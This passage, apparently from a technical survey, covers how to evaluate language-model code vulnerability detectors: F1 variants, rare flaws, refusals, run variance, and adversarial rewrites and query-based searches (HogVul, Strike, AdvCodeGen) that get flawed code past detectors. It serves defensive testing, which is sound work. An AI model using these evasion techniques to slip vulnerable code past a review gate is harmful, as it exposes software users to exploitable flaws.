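Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". One calculates F1 for each label and averages the scores. The other averages precision and recall across labels, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The two formulas can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5, and they can rank the same classifiers differently.

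Vulnerability studies use several of these scores. In *Smart Cuts* (2025), "F1-score" means macro F1, while *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) uses plain F1 for one task and weighted F1 for another. The choice can change whether a model appears better or worse than a constant alarm. In *SoK* (2025), a robustness study that also used 100 vulnerable and 100 benign functions, language models had weighted F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66. These are well above the constant alarm's weighted F1 of 0.333, but if they were plain F1 scores, every model would have done worse than the constant alarm. *SoK* measured the damage from attacks as a drop in accuracy, because four of its six attacks applied to only one of the two labels, so a reader can't subtract that drop from the clean weighted F1 score.

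### When vulnerable functions are rare

Precision also depends on $\pi$, the share of functions that are vulnerable. If $r$ is recall and $q$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+q(1-\pi)}$$

For the detector from the worked example, with 70% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, the formula gives a precision of about 7% when 2% of functions are vulnerable, and F1 is 0.12. The detector itself is exactly as good as before, but its scores now look like this:

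| Score | 50% vulnerable | 2% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "vulnerable" | 0.737 | 0.122 |
| Macro F1, average of the two F1 scores | 0.749 | 0.504 |
| Macro F1, from averaged precision and recall | 0.751 | 0.621 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.749 | 0.871 |
| Accuracy | 0.750 | 0.798 |

Weighted F1 and accuracy have gone up because benign functions now dominate both. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate here. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) reports that ReVeal, an older trained detector, reached 95% accuracy on a realistic dataset but only 2% precision and 10% recall.

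When flaws are rare, the same attack also causes a smaller absolute drop in F1. If the first attack again hides 40% of the flaws found, F1 falls from 0.12 to 0.07, a loss of about 0.05, compared with 0.218 on the balanced set.

The right value of $\pi$ varies by project. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) reports one vulnerable commit (a saved set of code changes) for every 17 safe ones in the video software FFmpeg, and one for every 127 in the Linux kernel. At those ratios, the example detector's precision would be about 17% and 3%. The ratios for single functions will differ, so a team should estimate $\pi$ from its own code and report precision for a low and a high guess of $\pi$.

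### Edits that make a detector more alarmist

Some edits raise recall. Suppose the team edits all 200 functions, and the detector now flags 90 of the vulnerable ones and 60 of the benign ones. F1 is 180/250, or 0.720, barely down from 0.737, but the number of false alarms has tripled. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports this kind of trade-off on one dataset, where rewrites that preserved the code's behaviour lowered precision and raised recall.

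The rise in recall can also hide the loss of flaws that the detector found before the edit. Of the 90 flaws found after the edit, 30 might be ones it missed in the clean run. It would then have lost 10 of its original 70, giving a conditional attack success rate of 14% even though recall rose by 20 points. A team has to count lost and gained flaws separately.

Deleting text that never runs can change the balance between flaws found and false positives. When Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor directives (instructions to the compiler) from unattacked code, Llama 3.1 8B found 1,685 flaws instead of 1,552, and its false-positive rate rose from 16.8% to 18.0%. CodeAstra found almost exactly as many flaws as before, but its false-positive rate fell from 70.0% to 63.4%. A test that edited only vulnerable functions would miss both changes in false-positive rate.

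Label counts also don't show when an alarm survives an attack for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scored the models' reasoning about each flaw as well as the verdict. Behaviour-preserving edits cut the F1 for reasoning by 26.7% with a basic prompt, and by 14.5% with a prompt that gave guidance on the CWE. If 12 of the 42 alarms that survive the first attack described the wrong flaw, a reviewer might well dismiss them, and useful recall would be 30%.

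### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

When fine-tuning raises a detector's recall, the team needs to know why. The detector may have become better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, or it may only have lowered its threshold for raising an alarm, which increases false alarms along with recall.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tested this in *Calibration Without Comprehension* on 834 Linux kernel code samples, half of them vulnerable and half the patched versions. They fine-tuned three models on each of five vulnerability datasets. The table shows results for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the older samples, where random guessing would average 50%.

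| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Vulnerable code labelled correctly (%) | Patched code labelled correctly (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.2 | 68.2 | 49.7 |
| Fine-tuned on VDISC | 90.4 | 7.3 | 48.9 |
| Fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 1.0 | 97.8 | 49.4 |

Training on VDISC nearly tripled recall, and training on PrimeVul almost eliminated it, but neither version could distinguish flawed code from its repaired version. F1 would obscure this shared failure, since the score calculated from these rates rises from 0.38 to about 0.64 with the VDISC training and falls to about 0.02 with the PrimeVul training.

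Zibaeirad and Vieira measure such leanings with the Directional Failure Index, which is the percentage of vulnerable samples labelled correctly minus the percentage of safe samples labelled correctly. It is +100 points for a detector that flags every sample, −100 for one that flags none, and −10 for the clean run in the worked example. Among the models they did not fine-tune, it ranged from −85.5 for GPT-4.1-mini to +94.8 for DeepSeek-R1, although both averaged about 50% correct. A perfect detector and a coin toss both score zero, so an index of zero doesn't prove that a detector is good.

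Llama 3.1 8B flagged 31% of the vulnerable code both in this study and in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Its false-positive rate was 17% on Sun and colleagues' ordinary benign functions and 32% on the patched kernel code. The prompts and the code differed, but the gap suggests that some of the model's apparent skill came from responding to features that vulnerable code shares with its patched versions but not with ordinary benign functions.

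If the test set includes patched twins, a team can score the detector on each pair. *AEGIS* subtracts the share of pairs in which the detector labels both versions incorrectly from the share in which it labels both correctly. On a fully paired test set, this equals recall minus the false-positive rate, so a team can't get a high score just by moving the detector's threshold.

By this measure, fine-tuning can improve discrimination. In Li and colleagues' test, OpenVul got both twins right in 21.08% of pairs and got at most 10.01% of pairs backwards, so its score is at least 11 points. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, got both twins right in 7.45% of pairs, so it scored at most 7.45 points.

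The two results are compatible. Zibaeirad and Vieira used one low-compute training method, LoRA, on existing datasets with many wrong labels, and asked the models to judge difficult kernel code without worked examples in the prompt. Their study is good evidence that this common approach mostly shifts the threshold for flagging code as vulnerable. It doesn't rule out other approaches, but the burden of proof is on a team that claims its fine-tuned detector is better.

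### Unreadable answers and refusals

The rule for scoring unreadable answers affects recall and F1 as well as the attack success rate. Suppose the detector clearly answered "benign" for only 20 of the 28 flaws lost in the first attack, and the program couldn't read its answers for the other 8.

| Treatment of unreadable answers | Found flaws hidden | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks the code | 20 of 70 (29%) | 50% | 0.588 |
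| Tester leaves them out | 20 of 62 (32%) | 46% | 0.545 |
| Gate lets the code through | 28 of 70 (40%) | 42% | 0.519 |

Leaving these answers out is the riskiest choice, because an attacker may have caused them. If all 28 answers had been unreadable, the attack success rate under that rule would be zero, while a permissive gate would have let through 28 flaws. The same problem arises in other fields. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of medical licensing questions, counts refusals and unreadable answers as wrong, so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a test of simulated survey answers, excludes invalid answers but also reports the score with each one counted as a failure. Reporting both bounds takes almost no extra work and would be sensible for detectors too.

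If a gate blocks code whenever the detector refuses to answer, a detector that refuses every request would have 100% recall and a 100% false-positive rate. The scores should therefore appear with the number of refusals and unreadable answers, for both benign and vulnerable code.

Zibaeirad and Vieira count missing verdicts as errors, which can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. On the older kernel samples, Qwen3-4B gave a verdict on 36.9% of the questions and got 14.3% of all questions right. After fine-tuning on the LineVul dataset, it answered 96.3% and got 49.7% of all questions right, an apparent gain of 35 points. Most of that gain came from answering more questions, since accuracy among the questions it answered rose only from 39% to 52%.

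### Repeated runs

Neef and colleagues ran each model three times on the same web plugins. No model gave consistent results throughout, and the Qwen models were the least consistent.

This variation can be mistaken for attack success. Suppose a detector always finds 50 of the 100 flaws, finds another 40 half the time, and never finds the last 10. On average it finds 70 in the clean run, including 20 of the 40 that it finds only half the time. If the team runs the same unedited code again, the detector will miss about 10 of those 20. The conditional attack success rate is then 14%, even without an attack. Recall stays at about 70%, because the detector also finds about 10 flaws that it missed the first time. Two such reruns would reduce complete resistance to 79%.

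An evaluation can separate an attack's effect from variation between runs by including an "attack" that changes nothing and reporting its success rate next to the others. If the model misses 10 of the flaws it first found when rerun on the same code, and 28 after a renaming attack, the renaming accounts for roughly 18.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise but may not remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that this setting cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers suspect that the remaining changes come from how hosted services process requests. A local model may vary less, which a team can check by running the clean set twice.

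The effect varies across the alarms. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran the same scans of JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 findings that matched its own scanner's, 134 appeared in every run. Only 22 of the 161 other findings did, though some of the 161 may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner missed.

An overall stability rate can hide how much the findings change between runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran ten identical scans with GPT-5-mini, and 93.1% of 8,115 candidate flaws got the same verdict every time. But each run reported only 125 to 147 findings, and 509 candidates switched between "buggy" and "false positive" at least once.

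If a detector runs several times on each function, the team also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Over three runs, the same imaginary detector finds 85 flaws on average if one alarm is enough, 70 by majority vote, and 55 if all three runs must agree. Accepting a single alarm also produces the most false alarms. An attacker who can submit the same code three times needs only one miss, so the detector's recall against that attacker is 55%, as under the strictest rule, regardless of its recall in the clean run.

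### The figures to report

The smallest useful set is mostly counts. The second column gives the values from the worked example, assuming that the detector repeats its verdicts exactly and always gives a readable answer, and that the edits don't affect benign functions.

| Figure | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Functions tested | 100 vulnerable, 100 benign |
| Flaws found and false alarms in the clean run | 70 and 20 |
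| Found flaws lost on rerunning unedited code | 0 of 70 |
| Found flaws hidden by each attack | 28 of 70, and 28 of 70 |
| Missed flaws newly found under each attack | 0 of 30, and 0 of 30 |
| False alarms after the same edits to benign code | 20 of 100 |
| Complete resistance, with the attacks named | 24 of 70 |
| Refusals and unreadable answers, with the scoring rule | 0 in every run |
| Clean precision at the expected share of vulnerable code | 7% at a share of 2% |

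Anyone can calculate plain, macro or weighted F1 for each run from these counts, so a team that also reports an F1 only has to say which version it used. The counts also show how few functions a percentage represents. Here, complete resistance of 34% means 24 functions, and a few different verdicts would change that percentage noticeably.

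## Fixed rewrites that leave the program's behaviour unchanged

The simplest attack applies one rule to every function in the test set, regardless of the detector's output. A script might rename every variable or add a block of code that never runs. Each rule requires one extra run of the detector, and a team can give the same edited functions to several detectors and compare the results directly. An attacker who picks the best edit for each function will usually fool the detector more often, so the success rate of a fixed rewrite is a low estimate of the risk.

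### The main kinds of rewrite

*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) lists 94 of these rewrites, collected from 28 publications. Renaming variables was the most common and appeared in 25 of the 28. Adding dead code (code that never runs) appeared in twelve, turning `for` loops into `while` loops in nine, and reordering statements in five. The table shows five kinds of rewrite applied to the vulnerable version of `set_name`.

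| Rewrite | Effect on `set_name` | Shortcut it can expose | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables and functions | `buf` becomes `v2` | Reacting to names that are common in vulnerable code | The script misses a use of the old name |
| Add code that never runs | A length check appears inside `if (0)` | Treating any length check as proof of safety | The condition is sometimes true |
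| Reorder independent statements | None, because each statement depends on the one before | Expecting statements in a familiar order | The statements weren't independent |
| Replace a statement with an equivalent | A loop copies the characters, and `strcpy` disappears | Reacting to the word `strcpy` | The loop stops after 15 characters, which removes the flaw |
| Change the layout | Extra spaces and line breaks | Reacting to formatting | A line break lands inside a macro and cuts it short |

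Comments don't affect the program either, but they can carry claims and instructions in plain English, which makes them a different kind of attack.

Here is `set_name` after a script has renamed the function and its variables:

```c
void f1(const char *v1) {
    char v2[16];
    strcpy(v2, v1);
    save_record(v2);
}
```

The script also has to rename every call to `set_name` elsewhere in the program. The edit leaves the overflow in place. If the detector flagged the original but labels this version benign, its original result depended on the names. `buf` suggests a buffer and `name` suggests user input, so a model could have learned to associate both with overflows.

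The second rewrite adds dead code:

```c
void set_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    if (0) {
        if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
    }
    strcpy(buf, name);
    save_record(buf);
}
```

The condition `0` is always false, so the length check never runs and the overflow remains. The check is copied word for word from the patched version. A detector that now answers "benign" has probably recognised the check without determining whether the program reaches it.

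The patched twin needs the opposite edit, which adds an unchecked `strcpy` inside a block that never runs. If the detector flags this version, it is reacting to the word `strcpy`.

### Checking each edited function

Published rewriting scripts often change what the program does. Hort and colleagues took 39 rewrites for C and C++ from the shared code of four publications and checked by hand up to 20 edited functions for each. They found errors in 23. One script moved the declaration of a loop counter into the first loop, although a later loop used the same counter. A renaming script failed on functions that contained assembly code. Some of these scripts came from other fields, such as disguising who wrote a program, and their creators had tested them on different code.

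A team should therefore check every edited function, starting with the simplest check, which is whether the edited program compiles with the same compiler and settings as the original. That would catch the misplaced loop counter. A function copied out of a project often won't compile by itself, so the team has to compile it with the rest of the project, which is a lot of work if the test set draws on many projects.

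Next, the team runs the project's tests on both versions. Suppose a script turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop and moves the line that advances the counter to the end of the loop body. A `continue` statement in the body would then skip that line, and the loop might never finish. The code still compiles, but a test that triggers the endless loop will hang. Tests that never call the edited function will pass regardless, so the team also has to confirm that the tests call it.

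Passing those tests doesn't show that the flaw has survived, because ordinary tests rarely trigger it. An edit that made `set_name` cut long names to 15 characters would remove the flaw but still pass any test that uses short names. The team needs an input that triggers the flaw and a tool that detects it. For C, one such tool is AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that stops the program when it writes outside a buffer. Both the original and the edited version should stop on a 16-character name but not on a 15-character one. The patched twin should handle both names without an error, before and after the edit.

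The test name should come in through the program's normal input, such as a network message, because calling the function directly wouldn't show that an attacker can still reach it. If a rewrite adds a variable, it can also change what the compiler places next to a buffer, and therefore what an overflow overwrites. The flaw is still present and "vulnerable" is still the right label, but an exploit written for the original program might no longer work.

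Finally, someone has to judge whether the edit looks natural. The team can mix edited functions with ordinary ones and ask programmers which they would send back to the author. Most programmers would probably query a length check inside `if (0)`. The team must remove any function that failed an earlier check, but it can keep one that only looks unnatural and should report that result separately.

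Checking only a sample of a script's output by hand can miss errors. A script that breaks one function in ten has a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of getting all 20 functions in a sample right. The 16 rewrites that Hort and colleagues kept may therefore include some faulty ones, as they acknowledge.

### How an invalid edit distorts the result

In the earlier worked example, the detector found 70 flaws in the clean run, and an attack appeared to hide 28 of them, or 40%. If the script had accidentally repaired 10 of those 70 functions and the detector had called 9 of the 10 "benign", those 9 answers would have been correct, and the attack would have hidden 19 of the 60 remaining flaws, or 32%. The detector would also have raised a false alarm on the tenth repaired function, which the original count treated as a flaw the attack failed to hide.

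The team should check every edited function before it looks at the detector's answers. If it checked only the 28 apparent successes, it would discard 9 of them but leave all 70 functions in the denominator, and report 19 of 70, or 27%.

Edits that don't compile cause a similar problem, because a "benign" label on broken code counts as a successful attack even though no attacker could use that code. An edit can also add a second flaw. If the detector flags the new flaw but misses the old one, it will appear to have resisted the edit.

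The result is also misleading if one set of functions is tested before the edit and a different set after it. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors*, Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga tested two older detectors on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. They renamed variables, split suspicious strings into pieces and added pointless calculations. They report that the accuracy of one detector, VUDENC, fell from 97.8% to 59.5%.

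All 42 edited samples were vulnerable, so accuracy on them equals recall. VUDENC's original recall was 80.8%, well below its original accuracy, so those figures must come from a test set that also contained benign code. It is fairer to compare that recall with the 59.5% on the edited samples, which gives a drop of 21 points instead of 38. Even this comparison uses different functions, because Farasat and colleagues don't report how many of the 42 VUDENC found before the edits. They also don't describe checking that the edited programs still ran. One of their renamings puts an object's name and a dot in front of an existing name, which works only if that object exists.

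### What a changed prediction means

Hort and colleagues applied their 16 remaining rewrites to Devign, a dataset of C functions, and found that 49% of predictions changed. They compared each prediction with the same model's answer on the original function, not with the true label, so the 49% is not a success rate. 25% of predictions changed from "vulnerable" to "benign", and 24% changed the other way.

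Some of those changes corrected wrong predictions. VulBERTa, the better of the two models, labelled only 64.7% of the original functions correctly. If the changes fell equally on its right and wrong answers, about 32% of its predictions would have gone from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right. The number of vulnerabilities hidden by the rewrites is smaller still, because it includes only vulnerable functions that the model had originally flagged. The published shares aren't enough to calculate a conditional attack success rate.

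However, a change rate near 50% could mean that the model is guessing, because a model that answered every edited function by tossing a coin would also change about half its predictions. Other results from the same experiment are consistent with guessing. When Hort and colleagues took a majority vote over the original function and its edited versions, accuracy fell to about 51% for VulBERTa and 48% for the other model, PLBART.

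Such mild edits had a surprisingly large effect. The test set held 2,732 functions, and on average 6.3 of the rewrites could be applied to each. Only four rewrites could be applied to every function. These four changed whitespace, comments or dead code, and they produced about 63% of all the edited functions. Some of the other rewrites applied to only three functions each. Hort and colleagues don't say whether the 49% is a share of all edited functions or an average over the rewrites. If it is an average over the rewrites, one that applied to three functions counts as much as one that applied to all 2,732.

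The models may have been extremely fragile, or the scripts may have unintentionally altered the files. Running unedited functions through the same scripts would have helped to tell these apart, but Hort and colleagues report no such control. The study is good evidence that published rewrites need checking, but weaker evidence about current detectors, since both models are much older and smaller than the ones teams now deploy.

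### Misleading names and false safety checks

*SoK*, a review from December 2025, tested vulnerability detectors with edits designed to mislead them in a particular direction. The researchers used 100 vulnerable and 100 benign functions in C and, judging by the sample counts, the same numbers in C++. They tested six large language models, all too large for a single ordinary GPU, and UniXcoder, a smaller, older model that they had fine-tuned on the dataset the test functions came from.

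| Edit | Functions edited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give pointers and arrays alarming names | 283 | Little effect |
| Rename a safe function "vulnerable" | 200 | Effective across the models |
| Rename an unsafe function "non-vulnerable" | 200 | Effective, but not always in the intended direction for GPT-4o and UniXcoder |
| Add safe uses of `strcpy` and `strcat` | 400 | Pushed three models towards "vulnerable" and the others towards "non-vulnerable" |
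| Add a safety function that doesn't remove the flaw | 28 | Effective across the models |
| Redefine a safe function's name to run unsafe code | 97 | Little effect |

Function names evidently mattered more than variable names. However, the description of the two function renamings conflicts with the sample counts. According to the description, one edit gave safe functions the name "vulnerable", but the counts for that edit list only vulnerable functions. The other renaming has the opposite mismatch. The discrepancy matters because calling a vulnerable function "vulnerable" would help the detector.

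The false safety function is the closest of the six rewrites to the dead length check in `set_name`. It worked on all the models, but on only 28 functions, so its exact success rate is uncertain. Redefining a safe function as an unsafe one changes the program's behaviour. The "vulnerable" label stays correct because the researchers made this edit only to functions that were already vulnerable. But a model that flags an edited function may be detecting the newly added flaw, so the models' apparent resistance to this edit is weak evidence that they are robust.

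The researchers ranked the models by the average relative change in their accuracy. GPT-4o lost 4.4%, UniXcoder 6.1%, o3 13.2%, Qwen3 14.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 14.9%, Llama 4 Scout 18.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.1%. Gemini had the best clean score of the six large models and lost the most under attack. The researchers conclude that clean performance and robustness are largely unrelated.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The clean F1 scores of the six large models were so close together that they could hardly show whether models with higher clean scores are also more robust. UniXcoder had a much higher clean score, about 0.85, and came second for robustness.

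GPT-4o's first place is also partly an artefact. Its accuracy on C++ rose by 6.7% on average under the first four attacks, which the researchers attribute largely to its low clean accuracy on the functions used for one of those attacks. In an average of relative changes, such a gain offsets real losses elsewhere. A team choosing between two detectors should still attack both, because these results don't justify skipping the test for the one with the better clean score.

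### Fine-tuned small models and patched code

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for a team with one GPU. The researchers fine-tuned five open-weight models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. One dataset combined vulnerable functions with their patched versions, and the other combined the same vulnerable functions with unrelated benign code. They trained each model on each dataset in two ways, with labels alone and with written explanations from a larger model.

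The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B before any rewriting. The difference between the two rates is Youden's index.

| Benign code in training | Training method | Benign code in test | Vulnerable code flagged (%) | Benign code flagged (%) | Difference (points) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Labels | Unrelated | 84.4 | 22.8 | 62 | 83.7 |
| Unrelated | Labels | Patched | 97.5 | 94.4 | 3 | 72.7 |
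| Patched | Labels | Patched | 72.4 | 62.5 | 10 | 66.1 |
| Unrelated | Explanations | Unrelated | 61.2 | 26.7 | 34 | 67.4 |
| Unrelated | Explanations | Patched | 63.4 | 59.7 | 4 | 60.9 |
| Patched | Explanations | Patched | 49.3 | 43.0 | 6 | 54.3 |

The model trained on labels appears to do very well when tested with unrelated benign code, but it flags nearly every function when tested with patched code. These rates imply that about 57% of the functions in the patched test were vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of about 73%, and no F1 reported for that test is higher.

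The second row has a problem. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, and the models ran at a temperature of zero, so the model should have found the same share of flaws in both tests if they used the same functions. Instead, it found 84.4% in one and 97.5% in the other. A likely explanation is that the researchers split each dataset into training and test functions separately. In that case, the model had already seen many of the test flaws in training, and it may have flagged the patched versions because they closely resembled functions it had memorised.

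The third row avoids this problem because the researchers kept each function and its patch on the same side of the split. The model still flagged 62.5% of the patched code and could barely distinguish it from vulnerable code.

Huang and colleagues then made seven copies of each test function, each with a different edit. They renamed the parameters, renamed the function, or added unreachable code, comments, spaces, line breaks or an unused function at the end. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models trained on labels. For models trained on explanations, it mostly fell by no more than 1.1 points, and a few scores rose slightly.

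These drops are averages over all seven rewrites, so they can be modest even if some rewrites have large effects. For example, if only two of the seven had any effect, those two would have to lower F1 by roughly 25 points each to give an average drop of 7.2. A team should report results for each rewrite separately, because an attacker will use whichever one works. These figures are also drops in F1, not conditional attack success rates.

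Training on explanations seems to make a detector steadier, but some of that steadiness may arise because its performance was already poor and had less room to fall. On patched code, Qwen3-8B's recall was 49.3% and its false-positive rate 43.0%, so its answers had little connection with the flaw even before the edits. In another of their results, Huang and colleagues found that models trained on labels scored higher when a patch changed more of the text, though the correlation was very weak. Models trained on explanations showed no such pattern, but the researchers similarly warn that these models' scores may have been too low for one to appear.

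### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

A detector that resists renaming may have learned to follow the program's behaviour, or only to cope with renamed code. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, introduced a test to tell which. They train a detector on functions altered by one rewrite and test it on functions altered by another.

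Let $S(a,b)$ be the detector's score when the training functions have had rewrite $a$ and the test functions have had rewrite $b$, with 0 for no rewrite. For each rewrite $k$, the test compares three changes from the clean score:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rewritten test only:}\quad & S(0,k)-S(0,0)\\
\text{same rewrite in training:}\quad & S(k,k)-S(0,0)\\
\text{different rewrite in training:}\quad & S(k,j)-S(0,0),\quad j\neq k
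\end{aligned}$$

Risse and Böhme used 11 rewrites, which gives 110 ordered pairs of different rewrites. They tested six of the leading open-source detectors of the time on two datasets. Training on the rewrite used in testing restored 69.0% of the lost performance on one dataset and 66.2% on the other, but training on a different rewrite increased the loss by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively.

For example, suppose rewriting the test functions lowers a detector's accuracy from 65% to 55%. At the rates for the first dataset, training on the same rewrite would bring accuracy back to about 62%, while training on a different one would push it down to about 52%. A tester who tried only the rewrite used in training would conclude that the training had mostly solved the problem. A team that retrains its detector on rewritten code therefore has to reserve some kinds of rewrite for testing.

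Risse and Böhme also tested the six detectors on vulnerable functions and their patched versions. After ordinary training, the detectors' average accuracy was worse than random guessing. Huang and colleagues confirm this weakness in newer and much larger models, and find that ordinary fine-tuning leaves models sensitive to harmless edits. But neither they nor *SoK* trained a model on one rewrite and tested it on another, so their results don't settle whether current small models also fail to apply what they learn from one rewrite to another.

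### Is random renaming a fair test?

One objection to testing a detector with random variable names is that it only reveals failures on code the detector will never be given. Programmers don't use names like `xq7_zk`, and an attacker who did would attract attention. Names also carry information. If a variable is called `trimmed_name`, an honest programmer has probably shortened its value somewhere, and a human reviewer would take that into account. A detector that ignored names completely might do worse on ordinary code.

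The usual reply is that random renaming is a diagnostic test, whether or not an attacker would use it. Renaming doesn't change what the program does, so the correct label stays the same. If the detector's label changes, something other than the program's behaviour must have influenced it. Risse and Böhme make this argument about harmless edits in general. The argument holds even if the new names are absurd, as long as the edit is valid and the detector always gives the same answer for the same code.

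Random names remove whatever the old names suggested and also make the code look strange, so a drop in detection could come from either. A team can separate these effects by adding a third version with plausible but uninformative names, such as `label` in place of `buf`. Suppose the detector finds 70 flaws in the original code and misses 20 of them when the names are random. If it misses 18 with plausible names, it was relying on the old names. If it misses only 2, the strange look of the code caused most of the loss.

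How much a detector's reliance on names matters depends on who writes the code. Some reliance is reasonable when the detector advises an honest developer, whose names are usually accurate. At a merge gate, the attacker chooses the names and can call an unchecked string `trimmed_name`. They can also search for the names that work best against the detector, which is likely to hide more flaws than random renaming does. A low success rate for random renaming is therefore weak evidence that the detector is ready for use at a merge gate, though a high rate is enough to show that it isn't.

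## Searching for the edit that defeats the model

Let $E(x)$ be the set of all valid edits to a vulnerable function $x$. An attacker can't hide the flaw in $x$ only if the detector still finds it under every edit in $E(x)$. A fixed rewrite tests one of these edits, so its success rate is a lower bound on the share of flaws that an attacker could hide. A search tests more edits and can raise that bound. Even a long search can't prove that a flaw is impossible to hide, because it may have missed an edit that works.

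Trying every possible edit is impractical even for a tiny function. A script could change three names in `set_name`: the function's own and those of its two variables. With 1,000 candidates for each, there are a billion versions. Testing them all would take more than three years at 9.8 decisions a second, the speed that De Wachter and colleagues measured for their small model. A search therefore has to use the detector's answers or parameters to decide what to try next.

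### Searching with queries

A query-based search makes a valid edit, runs the detector, and keeps the edit if it helped. Suppose the detector gives the original `set_name` a 90% probability of being vulnerable. Renaming `buf` lowers this to 80%, while renaming `name` lowers it only to 88%, so the search keeps the new name for `buf`. It then replaces `strcpy` with a loop, which lowers the probability to 55%. One more edit lowers it below 50%, and the label changes to "benign".

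Even if its gate shows only "pass" or "fail", a team that runs an open-weight model can usually read these probabilities by checking how likely the model is to write "benign" rather than "vulnerable". An attacker with a copy of the model can do the same. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability varies with that reasoning, so the score is noisier.

*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines renaming with changes to the code's structure. It keeps a group of candidates, each with its own set of new names, and moves each one towards the best names it has found and the best that any candidate has found. When new names stop lowering the detector's confidence, it switches to rewriting control structures, for example by turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop, and carries the best names over. Across three models and three datasets, it changed between 75% and 97% of the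 models' correct labels, averaging about 87%. ALERT, which only renames, averaged 61%, and an attack that only inserts dead code averaged 62%.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Strike, a program that uses a language model to propose structural edits. Strike inserts dead code, rewrites control structures, reorders independent statements and renames identifiers, in that order. At each stage it discards code that doesn't parse and keeps the version that most reduces the detector's confidence in the correct label. It overturned about 98% to 99% of correct labels on Juliet, a suite of artificial C test programs. However, the detectors had labelled only about 64% of the unedited code correctly, and the attack was almost as good at causing false alarms as at hiding flaws. These results suggest that the detectors had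 little firm basis for either label.

Both programs need a confidence score to work this way. The program in *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the detector's label. For each suitable piece of code, it picks one of 19 rewriting rules at random and has GPT-4o-mini apply the rule. If the detector still flags the result, the program tries another rule or adds another edit. The average success rate was 51%. Without the rules, it was 34% when GPT-4o-mini was simply asked to transform the code and 30% when it was told to evade a detector.

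| Program | Models attacked | Search effort per function | Success rate | Evidence that the edits were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HogVul | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | Reported as success per query | 75–97% | No compile rate in the conference paper |
| Strike | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, CodeT5 | 698 to 1,505 queries on average | 98–99% | About 88% of cases run; over 98% of those kept their original result |
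| AdvCodeGen | Four older code models, CodeGen2.5, StarCoder2 | Four successive edits | 14–82% | 149 of 160 unrelated programs still passed their tests |

Strike has the best evidence that its edits are valid. Duan and colleagues put each edited function back into its full program, then compiled and ran the original and edited versions with the same inputs. A vulnerable program had to fail in the same way after the edit. Counting only the edits that passed this check lowered the success rates by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, so invalid edits account for very little of Strike's success.

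The evidence for AdvCodeGen is weaker. Jung and colleagues ran their tests on ordinary programming exercises because the vulnerability datasets had none, so the results don't show that any flaw survived the edits. One of their rules turns an `if` into a `switch` that checks for the value 1. In C, any non-zero value counts as true, so when a condition such as `flags & 4` evaluates to 4, the edited code would take the wrong branch unless GPT-4o-mini avoided the error.

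### How far these results apply to current models

Most of the targets are CodeBERT and other small, older models that output only a label. The targets most like current small models are the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 in the AdvCodeGen tests and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which Duan and colleagues added. Strike overturned 99.96% of the Qwen model's correct labels, with an average of 806 queries. All the targets were fine-tuned classifiers, and none of the three studies attacked a model that follows written instructions and explains its answer. The studies are good evidence that search finds many more failures than a fixed rewrite, but their success rates can't be applied to today's detectors.

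Published rates are also hard to compare. Against CodeBERT on the BigVul dataset, ALERT succeeded 56% of the time in tests by Yang and colleagues and 2.5% in tests by Jung and colleagues. Each team fine-tuned its own copy of CodeBERT. Jung and colleagues also removed near-duplicates from the test set and attacked only vulnerable functions, while Yang and colleagues defined the goal of their attack to include both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. It is unclear which of these differences matters most. A team needs to run the search on its own detector, because a published rate could be wrong by a factor of 20.

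Testing should also use more than one kind of search. On BigVul, Jung and colleagues found that AdvCodeGen hid 72% of the flaws that CodeT5 had found, while ALERT hid only 3%. Against GraphCodeBERT, ALERT hid 52% and AdvCodeGen hid 14%. A team that chose AdvCodeGen because it worked better on CodeT5 would have judged GraphCodeBERT far more robust than it is.

### Searching with the model's parameters

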